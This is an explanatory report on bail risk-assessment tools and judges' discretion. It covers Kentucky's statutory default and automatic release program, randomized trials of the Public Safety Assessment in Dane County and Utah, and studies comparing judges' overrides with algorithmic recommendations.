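The data don't measure blame. Albright observed that judges released more of the people whom the recommendation covered, and several other motives would produce the same pattern. Judges may have obeyed a new statute. They may have taken it as a sign of how much risk the state would accept, and adjusted their own standards. Or they may have wanted to avoid explaining themselves on the phone, although saying "flight risk" takes little effort. The evidence counts against the idea that the recommendation only gave judges information about defendants,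 but it doesn't favor blame over the other motives.

The descriptions of the result have also changed, which shows how weak its link to blame is. In the earlier version, Albright wrote that recommendations gave judges "reputational cover". The April 2025 version refers to reduced liability, and the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website refers only to a change in "the cost of certain decisions". The last description fits the data best because it does not specify the cost.

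Albright's direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. According to a news report she cites, New York City judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man out on low bail killed people, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the low bail didn't fit the risk assessment. The Milwaukee case supports the claim that departing from an assessment attracts blame. But officials were blamed even though the court had set money bail and the man had paid it, so a small bail apparently doesn't protect officials from blame as the model assumes.

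Elections provide more direct evidence about blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* studies bail judges in competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges who were running again became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Soon after the election, they returned to normal. This suggests that public scrutiny affects how closely judges follow recommendations, at least harsh ones. But Kentucky's recommendation was lenient, and its judges run in nonpartisan races. A closer test would compare Kentucky judges about to retire with those who expected to face voters. If blame drove the response to the 2011 law, the retiring judges should have responded less.

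### Why the cut-off was 14

The recommendation's effect depended on where the state drew the line. The line at 14 covered 90 percent of cases, while a line at 4, which would have matched judges' existing practice, would have covered about 32 percent. Roughly 58 of every 100 defendants must therefore have scored between 4 and 13, and the legislature was asking judges to change their practice for this group.

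A cut-off of 2 would have meant recommending money bail more often than judges already set it. Albright uses Cowgill and Stevenson's phrase "algorithmic social engineering" for adjusting recommendations to suit a policy goal. A legislature is entitled to make that choice, but a cut-off can make it look like a technical result.

A cut-off of 4 would have matched the total number of people judges released but changed who they were. Judges had been setting money bail for 40 percent of people with 0 points and releasing 18 percent of people with 13.

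Judges also distinguished levels of risk less finely than the scoring scale allowed. The rate of non-financial release fell steadily as scores rose from 0 to 5, but was about the same for every score from 6 to 13. Albright suggests that judges could easily recognize someone with almost no record, but that several risk factors made the phone call longer without showing whether the person scored 6 or 13.

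The law attached the recommendation to the words "low" and "moderate", and Kentucky Pretrial Services decided which scores those words covered, so the legislature did not choose the number 14 by itself. The agency had moved the upper limit of the moderate level shortly before the law took effect. In 2013 it adopted a different tool, which again changed who qualified for the statutory default without a vote in the legislature.

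### Release without a judge

Kentucky's next change took some cases away from judges. The Kentucky Supreme Court, which oversees the state's pretrial agency, tried a program called Administrative Release in a few counties in September 2013. In November 2015 the court set common rules and let each judge decide whether to use them. About 80 of the 120 counties joined during 2016, and the last 17 joined in January 2017, when the program became mandatory statewide.

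Under the program, a pretrial officer checks whether an arrested person qualifies. Anyone who does leaves jail on recognizance, with no telephone call to a judge. The judge can't override the release beforehand. According to Albright's study of the program, the 2017 rules had three requirements:

- The arrest had to be an ordinary one. People whom police had arrested on an indictment, on a bench warrant or for violating release conditions did not qualify.
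- Every charge had to be a nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanor, such as shoplifting, disorderly conduct or driving without insurance. The rules also excluded some misdemeanors, including contempt of court, violating a protective order and drunk driving that caused an injury.
- The person's combined PSA score had to be below 8 on a scale from 2 to 12. Someone under 23 who had missed court once in the past two years and had served time for a misdemeanor would score 8 and fail this requirement.

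The charge requirement excluded far more people than the score did. About 75 percent of cases had a score below 8, but only 34 percent had eligible charges, and 21 percent met all three requirements. So although the score had become part of a binding rule, the list of offenses the Supreme Court wrote had more effect on who qualified.

Albright compared eligible with ineligible cases in the same county, before and after the program began there. She used about 137,000 cases from 99 counties, leaving out 21 counties that had started under different rules. Before the program, judges released 20 percent of eligible people on recognizance. The program raised that share by 50.5 percentage points. In the counties that joined last, the share rose from about 20 percent to about 90 percent. It probably fell short of 100 percent mainly because Albright had to infer eligibility from court records, which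 sometimes lack details that pretrial officers had.

The program's 50-point rise is more than three times the size of the 2011 recommendation's effect, partly because the two figures measure different things. The 2011 figure counts release on an unsecured bond as non-financial release, while the later one counts only release on recognizance. About 30 of the 50 points were people who would have gone home on an unsecured bond anyway.

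Money bail is a fairer basis for comparison. The program cut its use among eligible people by 20.6 percentage points from 32.9 percent, a 63 percent drop. The closest group in the 2011 study is misdemeanor defendants with no risk points. Before the recommendation, 34 percent of them did not get non-financial release, and that share then fell by about 15 percentage points, or 44 percent, because of the recommendation. The groups are not identical, and the 63 percent figure is probably too low because of the errors in inferring eligibility. But for minor cases like these, a recommendation that judges could ignore seems to have had more than half the effect of a binding rule, at least at first.

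The baseline of 32.9 percent also suggests that little of the 2011 law's effect remained. Several years after the default began, judges were still setting money bail for about a third of people with minor charges and scores low enough to qualify for automatic release.

### What happened to the people released

Bail amounts were usually small. They averaged $360 before the program for eligible people, including those who owed nothing, and the most common change was from $500 to nothing. Even so, the share of eligible people who left jail within a day rose by 13.7 percentage points, from 76.6 percent, and the average time in jail fell by almost 21 hours, from 49 hours.

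The share of people who missed court rose by 3.3 percentage points from 10.7 percent. The share rearrested before trial rose by 0.7 points from 8.4 percent, but that estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no change. Albright calculates that the program spared people a total of 26 days in jail for each additional missed court date.

She also separated the effects of dropping money bail and dropping unsecured bonds, using the fact that some counties had relied mostly on one and some on the other. Dropping unsecured bonds barely affected missed court dates or rearrests, apparently because few defendants took the threat of a later bill seriously. For every 100 people who no longer had to pay money bail, about 47 more left jail within a day, about 12 more missed court, and about 5 more were rearrested. The increase in rearrests is statistically significant with only one of her two methods.

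People who got recognizance only because of the program were about twice as likely to miss court as people whom judges would have released that way anyway. Judges had therefore been picking out a safer group before the program, even though their decisions looked harsh next to the recommendation. But the conditions they set for everyone else changed whether a person came to court in only about 6.5 percent of cases. Judges seem to have ranked these defendants reasonably well but set conditions for far more of them than needed any.

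Albright found no sign that judges made up for the program by becoming harsher toward people who didn't qualify. Police and pretrial officers also didn't seem to change how they classified cases to keep people out of the program.

### Narrower rules since 2024

The program grew during the pandemic and has since shrunk. According to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, the Supreme Court temporarily extended it in April 2020 to people charged with nonviolent, nonsexual Class D felonies, the least serious kind, unless they had a high-risk score for new crime. Officers could already release many low-level felony defendants this way but weren't doing so.

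On January 1, 2024, the court renamed the program the Pre-Arraignment Release Protocol and began excluding some defendants from it. *Pretrial Release Decisions and Outcomes 1/1/2025* (Christopher, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2025), by three data analysts and an officer at the state court administration, lists the changes. The 2024 order excluded anyone on supervised felony probation, people facing certain charges from a disaster or civil unrest, and some first-time drunk drivers, such as those with a child under 12 in the car. In January 2025, the court excluded Class D felony defendants with moderate scores for both missing court and new crime. In June 2025, it excluded everyone with a Class D felony drug charge.

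Each order overrode the score for a category of defendants. A defendant with a Class D drug charge and a low score could be released without seeing a judge in May 2025 but not in June.

The automatic protocol also requires some judgment. Offense codes don't show whether a drunk-driving crash seriously injured someone, so pretrial officers read the police narrative for signs of this, such as an ambulance taking away someone other than the defendant. If an officer releases an ineligible person by mistake, the agency notifies a judge, who may issue a warrant.

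The court system reports how many people are released by each route. *Pretrial Release Outcomes FY 2023-2024 Statewide* (Christopher, Rowe and Sturtevant, 2024) covers about 236,000 criminal cases over two years in district court, where most cases start. The 2025 report covers about 24,000 felony cases there.

| How custody ended | All criminal cases, July 2022 to June 2024 | Felony cases, January to July 2025 |
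|---|---|---|
| Released under the protocol, without a judge | 18% | 6% |
| Non-financial release | 23% | 23% |
| Paid money bail | 26% | 28% |
| Held until the case ended | 24% | 16% |
| Held until indictment | 7% | 27% |
| Other | 2% | 2% |

The felony column adds up to more than 100 percent, partly because of rounding and partly because the court's rows add up to slightly more than its total. Release without a judge fell from 19 percent of all cases in the first year to 17 percent in the second, when the 2024 order took effect halfway through. The most recent bail order required money in 69 percent of the felony cases, and defendants paid it in about 40 percent of those.

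People who don't qualify for automatic release still go before a judge, much as they did in 2011. According to *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview*, a presentation by Darcy, the agency's executive officer, the judge gets the police citation, the defendant's record in Kentucky and elsewhere, and a report with both the PSA scores and a recommendation. Since 2017, one group of employees has calculated the scores and another has dealt with the jails and courts.

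The judge's decision can matter a great deal for these people. McKay describes Keith White, whom police arrested in Fayette County in August 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. White couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before trial.

It is unclear how often Kentucky's judges depart from the recommendation today. The 2025 tables sort felony cases by charge and type of release but not by risk level, so a money-bail order could be an override or an order for a high-risk defendant. The Kentucky Court of Justice's *Analytics* page lists the court system's reports through March 2026, and none of the titles from 2025 or 2026 concerns departures from the score.

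A current override rate would also be hard to compare with the rates from 2011. Suppose that 90 defendants are recommended for release, and 20 of them have minor charges. A judge releases 16 of those 20 and 30 of the other 70 without money bail, overriding the recommendation in 44 of 90 cases, or 49 percent. If the protocol then releases those 20 automatically and the judge treats everyone else as before, the override rate rises to 40 of 70, or 57 percent.

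## Randomized trials of the Public Safety Assessment

The Kentucky studies compare different periods or adjacent scores, and each comparison depends on assumptions that are hard to check. Random assignment removes most of those assumptions. If chance decides which cases reach the judge with a score, the two groups of cases differ only by luck, so a clear difference in decisions can be attributed to the score. A research team based mainly at Harvard has run such trials of the PSA, which Kentucky adopted in 2013, and has published results from Dane County, Wisconsin, and four counties in Utah.

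### How the PSA works

The PSA uses nine facts, which court staff can look up without interviewing anyone. One is the person's age, and the other eight concern the current charge and the person's record. Race and sex are not among them. The tool gives a score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another from 1 to 6 for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. The same fact can earn different points on each scale:

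| Fact | Missed court | New arrest | Violence flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | – | 2 if under 23 | 1 if under 21 with a violent charge |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Another case pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Past misdemeanor conviction | 1 for any conviction | 1 | 1 for any conviction |
| Past felony conviction | (same point) | 1 | (same point) |
| Past violent convictions | – | 1, or 2 for three or more | 1, or 2 for three or more |
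| Missed court in the past two years | 2, or 4 for two or more | 1, or 2 for two or more | – |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Past sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |

The weights seem to come from a regression model, as those of Kentucky's old tool did. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the designers rounded the results to whole numbers to make scoring easier.

The invented defendant from earlier scored 12 points on Kentucky's old tool, with a pending case, a missed court date, a misdemeanor conviction and no verified means of support. In this example, the defendant is 30, is charged with shoplifting and missed court last year.

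- Missed court: 1 for the pending case, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed date make 4 points, which convert to a score of 4 out of 6.
- New arrest: 3 for the pending case, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date make 5 points, which also convert to a score of 4.
- Violence flag: the pending case and the conviction make 2 points. The flag needs 4, so there is no flag.

The PSA adds no points for the defendant's lack of a means of support. If the defendant were 22 instead of 30, the new-arrest total would be 7 points and the score would be 5.

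The recommendation comes from a local table called a Decision Making Framework. Dane County's table also considers the type of charge and has four possible recommendations, ranging from release on a signed promise to money bail with the strictest conditions. A defendant with two scores of 4 could be recommended for release in one county and money bail in another.

### Dane County: the same number of releases

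At an arrested person's first hearing in Dane County, a judge chooses between a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return, and money bail. Wisconsin has no commercial bail bond companies, so people given money bail must deposit the sum with the court.

The trial assigned cases to two groups by case number, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). A clerk numbered the cases in sequence, and the judge received a printout only in even-numbered cases. It showed the scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history they were based on. Prosecutors couldn't see the numbers in advance, so they couldn't choose a case's group. In both groups, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defense lawyer about the defendant's job, family and time in the area.

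The trial enrolled cases from the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019, but the published results cover only the first year's cases. The researchers kept only each person's first arrest, which left 1,891 cases, about 40 percent of all those in the trial. The judge received the printout in 948 of these cases.

On average, the PSA made the judge neither stricter nor more lenient. The judge released 705 people on signature bonds in each group, 75 percent of those without a PSA printout and 74 percent of those with one. Bail amounts also barely differed. The judge set bail above $1,000 for 106 people without a printout and 113 with one.

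### Where the 70 percent comes from

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received the PSA in this trial followed its recommendations 70 percent of the time. Decisions matched the recommendations at the same rate in cases where the judge did not receive the PSA.

Court staff calculated the PSA for every case, so the researchers know what it would have recommended even when the judge never saw it. According to a table in the 2024 draft by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, a later analysis of the same cases, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 659 of 943 cases (69.9 percent) without the printout and in 716 of 948 (75.5 percent) with it. The estimated effect of showing the judge the PSA is the difference between these rates, 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 2 to 10 points.

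The mistake is easy to make because the draft says that the judge goes against the PSA in "slightly more than 30%" of cases without specifying which group the figure describes. The agreement rate is also less impressive than it sounds, because some agreement would occur by chance. The PSA recommended release in about 64 percent of cases and the judge released 75 percent. Two people choosing defendants at random to release at those rates would still agree in about 57 percent of cases.

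The printout increased the judge's agreement with the PSA but left the number of releases unchanged, because it made the judge stricter with some defendants and more lenient with others. By the same counts, when the PSA recommended money bail, the judge set it for 43 percent of defendants without the printout and 52 percent with it. When the PSA recommended release, the judge released 85 percent without the printout and 89 percent with it.

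### Women, men and race

Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the PSA printout made the judge more lenient toward women at every level of risk and stricter toward men at higher risk. In their data, 79 percent of women received a signature bond without the printout and 84 percent with it. For men, the shares were 74 percent without it and 72 percent with it. The gap between the sexes was about 5 points without the printout and 12 points with it.

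Chance could easily produce a change of that size, since only 400 of the people in the study were women. The direction is also a little surprising. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2016 study by Skeem and colleagues, which found that tools that ignore sex can overstate women's risk. One might expect such a tool to make a judge harsher toward women, unless the judge had been overestimating their risk by even more.

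The team found that the printout had no substantial effect on racial differences. Without it, 77 percent of white defendants and 73 percent of non-white defendants received signature bonds. With it, 75 percent and 74 percent did.

### Were the recommendations too severe?

Imai and colleagues sorted people into three types to judge the recommendations themselves. A "safe" person stays out of trouble whatever the judge decides, a "preventable" person gets into trouble only if released on a signature bond, and a "risky" person gets into trouble either way. Good recommendations would make the judge more lenient with safe people and stricter with preventable ones.

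Nobody can observe a person's type, because the judge makes only one decision about each person. The researchers estimated the types from age, sex, race and criminal record, assuming that the judge knew nothing else that mattered. That assumption is doubtful because defense lawyers sometimes told the judge about jobs and families, and the researchers also calculated how the results would change if it were false. They concluded that both the recommendations and the judge's own decisions may be unnecessarily severe unless a county gives heavy weight to preventing missed court dates and new crimes.

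In the 2020 version, 29 percent of people missed a court date, while in the 2024 draft the figure is 18 percent for the same 1,891 cases. The counts of the judge's decisions are the same in both, so the agreement rates are unaffected, but early findings that depend on missed court dates deserve less weight.

### The judge, the judge with the PSA, and the PSA alone

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), the published version of the later analysis, examines whether the PSA reduced the judge's mistakes. It covers two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to someone who is then arrested again, and requiring money bail from someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond. Court records can show only the first kind.

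Researchers can't observe whether people given money bail would have been arrested if released. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes this as the core problem of such evaluations, because the data come from the decision system that researchers hope to improve. Random assignment offers a way around it. Suppose cases are randomly split into two groups of 1,000, the judge sees the PSA for only one group, and the judge releases 750 people in each. Without the PSA, 560 of those released avoid arrest, and with it 570 do. Because the groups are alike, about the same number of people in each would have avoided arrest if the judge had released everyone. With the PSA, the judge therefore gave money bail to about 10 fewer people who would have avoided arrest, although the total number of such people is unknown. Releases that led to an arrest also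 fell from 190 to 180, so the judge made about 20 fewer mistakes overall.

The PSA made no statistically significant difference to either kind of mistake or to their total. With the PSA, the judge agreed with the recommendations slightly more often, but neither the judge's decisions overall nor the overrides were noticeably better.

No group of defendants had their bail set by the PSA alone, so the researchers could calculate only a range for how it would have done. They knew what defendants did when the judge released them despite a PSA recommendation of money bail. But they couldn't know what defendants would have done on a signature bond when the judge set money bail against a release recommendation, which happened in 9 percent of the cases without a printout. They calculated the two ends of the range by assuming the best and then the worst about those defendants.

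Following the PSA alone would have led to money bail in 36 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for the judge without the PSA. Unnecessary bail would have increased, with no clear reduction in releases followed by an arrest. According to the abstract, replacing the judge with the PSA "yields worse classification performance", but how much worse depends on how someone weighs the two mistakes. The judge clearly does better if one unnecessary bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by an arrest. Below that ratio, neither clearly does better, so the trial doesn't settle the question for someone who thinks a release followed by an arrest is the worse mistake. The PSA alone didn't clearly do better at any ratio the researchers tried.

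The result also depends partly on the table Dane County used to turn scores into recommendations. A more lenient table would have recommended bail for fewer people with the same scores, and might have compared better with the judge's decisions.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the kinds of cases in which the PSA would help, and found that the judge should follow it only when both six-point scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on. Showing the printout only in the cases where it helped most would have cut the share of wrong decisions by just 1 percentage point or so. A language model, Llama 3, was also harsher than the judge when the researchers gave it the PSA's inputs. It had none of the judge's other information and is much weaker than current models, so this result is weak evidence of what a newer model could do with a full case file.

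### Utah: the same influence on much stricter judges

The Utah trial covered Davis, Morgan, Utah and Weber counties, where a judge makes the first bail decision online from a file, without a hearing or arguments from either side. The file contained the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer explaining the arrest, and any criminal history the judge chose to look up. For a random half of defendants, it also contained the PSA. Anyone arrested again stayed in the same group. The trial left out people with out-of-state records that Utah's software couldn't read. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests from the trial.

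The judges were far stricter than the PSA. Without it, they set money bail for most of the people it would have recommended releasing. The Utah figures below come from adding up the paper's percentages for each combination of decision and recommendation.

| | Dane County, no PSA | Dane County, PSA | Utah, no PSA | Utah, PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended release | 64% | 65% | 66% | 64% |
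| Judge released without money bail | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Matched when the PSA recommended release | 85% | 89% | 20% | 28% |
| Matched when it recommended something stricter | 43% | 52% | 85% | 84% |

The PSA's effect on agreement was nearly the same in both places, at about 6 points. The agreement rates differ by almost 30 points because Dane County's judge made decisions closer to the recommendations even without the PSA.

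In Utah, the PSA moved judges almost entirely toward leniency. Judges who saw it released about 5 more people in every 100, an increase of more than a quarter. With nearly 5,000 people in each group, that difference is too large to be chance. Judges already set money bail for most people with a stricter recommendation, so the PSA could do little to make them harsher. Those who saw the PSA still overrode more than 70 percent of its release recommendations.

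It isn't clear why Utah's judges were so strict. Deciding from files may be part of the reason, because a judge with only the officer's account has heard nothing in the defendant's favor. A later hearing can also change the first decision, so a judge may see money bail as a temporary precaution. The trial didn't test either explanation, since every judge worked from files.

The extra releases did not clearly lead to more new arrests. Within two years, police had arrested about 16 percent of the defendants whose judges did not see the PSA and 17 percent of those whose judges did, a difference that chance could easily produce. These figures combine the paper's arrest rates for each type of decision.

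The paper mainly proposes a "triage score," which would estimate what each person would do under each possible decision. The PSA estimates only what a person will do after release without money bail. Two defendants could get the same risk score because each has a 30 percent chance of a new arrest if released without bail, even though bail would cut the first person's chance to 10 percent and leave the second's at 30. With a triage score, officials would then specify how bad they consider each result, including the regret of having set bail for someone who didn't need it.

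When this method is applied to the Utah data, the result depends on how officials weigh the outcomes. The more weight they put on avoiding money bail, the more often decisions made with the PSA are better than those made without it, as one would expect of a tool that made judges more lenient. For other weights, the data don't show which decisions are better. The judges held no hearing, so the researchers had the same documents as the judges, which makes their estimates more believable than those from Dane County. But the researchers still needed a model to extract the relevant information from the officers' written accounts.

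### Limits of the two trials

Random assignment shows that the printout or file caused the differences, but not which part did. The PSA score came with a recommendation and a summary of the person's record, and a judge might respond to any of these. A judge without the PSA may have had a less complete picture of the record. Albright's study of Kentucky better separates the effect of the score from that of the recommendation, although cases there weren't randomly assigned. The trials also tested advice that judges could ignore for any reason, so they don't show what a legal default would do.

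Judges in both trials decided cases with and without the PSA. A judge who sees it in half of all cases may learn what tends to produce a high score and use that knowledge in the other half. That would make the two groups of decisions more alike and hide some of the PSA's influence. Imai and colleagues checked the Dane County data for effects of one case on another and found none that concerned them, but such a check could miss a slow change in a judge's habits. Assigning whole courthouses to use the PSA or not would avoid the problem but would require many more judges.

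The Dane County papers refer to "the judge" throughout, and the 2025 paper says that the same judge decided cases with and without the printout. If one person made all 1,891 decisions, the trial measured that person's response to the PSA very well but provides little evidence of how other judges would respond. The large differences among Kentucky's judges suggest that others would respond differently, and the Utah results support this.

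The trials also cover a short period of use. The Dane County results come from the first year of a two-and-a-half-year trial, and Imai's list of publications, which runs into 2026, includes no analysis of the full sample. First-year results can't show whether Dane County's judge would have come to rely on the PSA more or moved away from it, as Kentucky's judges did from their default.

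## Bail judges whose overrides were checked against outcomes

In Dane County, the PSA alone did no better than the judge. Much of the hope for risk scores in bail comes from a more favorable 2018 study, in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on New York City bail cases and simulated letting it choose whom to detain. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the model could have cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no more crime, or cut crime by up to 24.7 percent with no more jailing, though "crime" here mostly means missing a court date.

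The model gained most in cases where judges misjudged risk because of the current charge. They often released high-risk people whose charge was minor and treated low-risk people as high-risk when the charge was serious. Stricter judges jailed more people, but they chose the additional people from across the risk ranking instead of from the top. Kleinberg's team also trained a model to imitate the judges, and it did better than they did. It copied their general habits but not their variation from case to case, which suggests that some of that variation made their decisions worse.

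The 42 percent figure comes from a simulation in which the algorithm made the decisions, so it doesn't predict what a risk score would do in a courthouse. Judges can override a score, and their overrides kept Kentucky's gains small. Most courts also use simple point-based scores rather than machine learning. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may have been deliberate attempts to spare someone's job or family. Kleinberg's team checked this for employment and marital status, and the gains remained, but judges could have had many other reasons.

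The economist Ashesh Rambachan reanalyzed the New York data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20 percent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide only where judges made those mistakes gave better results than the judges alone. Whether it was better to let the algorithm make every decision depended on how much weight one gave to crime and to jailing.

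### The missing outcomes

Like the Dane County trial, the New York comparisons cannot show how detained people would have behaved if released. Released people with the same scores are a poor basis for estimating this if the judge had a good reason to treat the detained people differently, such as a threat described in the police report.

New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar people. Kleinberg's team could therefore use the lenient judges' releases to infer how some of the people jailed by strict judges would have behaved. There were no such releases to compare with for people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so the team tried a range of assumptions about them.

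Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, applied a similar idea to judges who already had a risk score and could override it. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city. Like the PSA, the city's tool gives one score from 1 to 6 for missing court and another for a new arrest, but the city developed it using data on its own defendants. It recommends detention only when the new-arrest score is 6, which happens in about 16 percent of cases.

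The judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report. Hearings took less than five minutes. The defendant appeared by video, and a prosecutor was almost never present. The report contained the scores and the recommendation, along with facts that the tool did not use, such as the defendant's address, a detailed description of the charges and any warnings from the pretrial officer. The researchers could therefore read nearly everything the judge had read.

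### How often the judges overrode the tool

Judges released 54 percent of the people the tool recommended detaining and detained 12 percent of those it recommended releasing. Because release recommendations were far more common, there were about 8 lenient overrides and 10 harsh ones in every 100 cases. Judges agreed with the tool in 82 percent of cases.

The recommendation also seems to have had some influence. At the cut-off where it changed from release to detention, the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points. But the score on the report changed from 5 to 6 at the same cut-off, so it's unclear whether the judges were responding to the recommendation or the score.

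The override figures depend on whether the defendant got out, whatever the judge ordered. If the tool recommends release and the judge sets money bail, the case counts as agreement when the defendant pays and as a harsh override when the defendant can't. The tool never recommends money bail, yet 37 percent of the people who got out had a money condition from their first hearing. The override rate would have been much higher under the Kentucky definition, which counted any money bail for a covered defendant as an override.

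### Comparing each judge with the tool

Comparing judges by misconduct rate (the share of released people who miss court or are arrested again) would be unfair to some of them. A judge who releases 95 percent of defendants and one who releases 75 percent have chosen to accept different levels of risk, and neither choice is a prediction error. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. Any difference between the two results comes from which people the judge released, not how many.

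In an invented example, a judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 800. The tool would have released the 800 with the lowest scores.

| Defendants | Number | Later misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, judge released | 720 | 90 |
| Low score, judge detained | 80 | Unknown |
| High score, judge released | 80 | 22 |
| High score, judge detained | 120 | Unknown |

The judge's misconduct rate is 112 out of 800, or 14 percent. The tool would have released everyone in the first two rows, but nobody knows how the 80 people in the second row would have behaved. The tool's rate would be 11 percent if none of them had committed misconduct and 21 percent if all of them had, so the judge might be better or worse than the tool.

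Other judges' decisions can narrow this range. Judges are assigned at random, so they all see similar people. Suppose that among people with low scores, judges who release 80 percent see a misconduct rate of 12 percent, and judges who release 90 percent see 12.5 percent. Extending a straight line through those two points gives a misconduct rate of 13 percent for a judge who releases everyone with a low score, as the tool would.

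Thirteen percent of 800 is 104 people, so following the tool would have led to 8 fewer cases of misconduct than the judge's decisions did. This judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate, because the 80 high-scoring people the judge released accounted for 22 cases, while the 80 low-scoring people detained in their place would have accounted for 14.

Angelova and colleagues drew such lines for a range of score cut-offs to compare every judge with the tool at the right release rate. They compared defendants who came in on the same kind of shift, because different judges worked days, nights and weekends. They also corrected for chance, since a judge with few cases can look very good or very bad by luck.

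The method assumes that the lines continue in the same direction beyond the judges' actual decisions. In this city they usually didn't have to continue far, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. When the researchers extended the lines only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or the worst about everyone else, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the tool. If they hadn't used the assignment of judges, the data would have been consistent with any share of judges doing worse, from 0 to 98 percent.

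### Nine in ten did worse

In the main estimate, 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool would have done at the same release rate, and 10 percent did better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang report the same shares in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate among released people by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. A more sophisticated machine-learning model, like the one Kleinberg's team used, would have lowered the rate by only another 0.4 points, so the city's simpler tool did nearly as well.

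The researchers also estimated that 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 percent to nearly all judges.

The researchers also point out that releasing everyone would have produced a lower misconduct rate than the judges achieved, 14.7 percent instead of 15.9. These rates cover only released defendants, though, and the total number of misconduct cases would still have risen. Out of 100 defendants, the judges released 83, of whom about 13 missed court or were arrested again. Releasing all 100 would have led to about 15 such cases.

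By this arithmetic, the 17 people in jail would have added only 1 or 2 cases, a rate of about 9 percent. That is lower than the rate for the people the judges released, which suggests that the judges on the whole detained the safer defendants. Given the margin of error on the 14.7 percent, the rate for detained people could be anywhere from zero to about 20 percent, so some of them may have been riskier than those released. Even 20 percent would be a poor result for a system that is supposed to detain only the most dangerous people.

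These findings seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where the judge clearly did better than the PSA alone if unnecessary bail is counted as the worse mistake. Part of the difference arises because the Dane County researchers tested the PSA with the county's own strict table, while Angelova's team in effect moved the cut-off to match each judge. The Dane County judge also sometimes heard from a defense lawyer, while public defenders in the mid-Atlantic city said little at the hearings.

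### What the better judges did differently

Judges who did well against the tool in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after a correction for noise, so the difference between judges was not just luck. But the researchers couldn't reliably estimate any one judge's performance, so they sorted the judges into two rough groups. They labeled a judge "high-skill" if the estimated chance of doing worse than the tool was below 90 percent, so a judge who was 80 percent likely to be worse than the tool would count as high-skill.

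Despite this loose definition, the high-skill group beat the tool by 1.5 percentage points on average, while the low-skill group did worse than the tool by 3.5 points. Those averages fit the overall shortfall of 2.4 points only if the high-skill group handled about a fifth of the cases, so it is larger than the 10 percent in the headline result.

The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. Years of experience, gender, race, party and a background as a prosecutor didn't predict which group a judge was in. Only past work in law enforcement did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

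The high-skill and low-skill judges differed in how they used facts that the tool left out. Angelova and colleagues modeled each group's decisions from the facts that the tool also used, much as Kleinberg's team had modeled the New York judges' decisions. The two models performed almost identically, a little worse than the tool. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their decisions, so the other facts they considered were helping them, while the low-skill judges did worse than the model of theirs.

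Low-skill judges were much less likely to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely than high-skill judges to release people charged with violence against an adult and people the pretrial officer had warned about, both of which did predict misconduct. These habits explain only about 1 of the 3.5 points by which low-skill judges trailed the tool. The rest came from decisions that the researchers' model couldn't predict even with the extra facts from the report, which suggests inconsistency more than a mistaken rule.

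At the same risk score, low-skill judges were about 10 percentage points more likely than high-skill judges to set money bail, and their decisions were especially poor when they did. The report did not cover the defendant's finances, so a judge who set bail had to guess whether the defendant could pay. High-skill judges were about 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9 percentage points more likely to set drug or alcohol conditions.

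This means high-skill judges may not be better at prediction. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate without having picked safer people. The method can't separate skill at prediction from skill at ordering supervision or treatment, although both would be reasons to let the judge keep deciding.

In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the low-skill judges gave more weight than the high-skill judges to demographic facts, mainly race, and less to mental health, substance abuse and money when deciding whether to set money bail.

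### After a violent arrest

The researchers also found that judges released defendants at a lower rate after handling the case of someone arrested for homicide or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release. The rate was 5.4 percentage points lower for the next four shifts, then returned to normal. Judges became stricter even though a different judge had usually released that person and the arrest provided almost no information about the next defendant.

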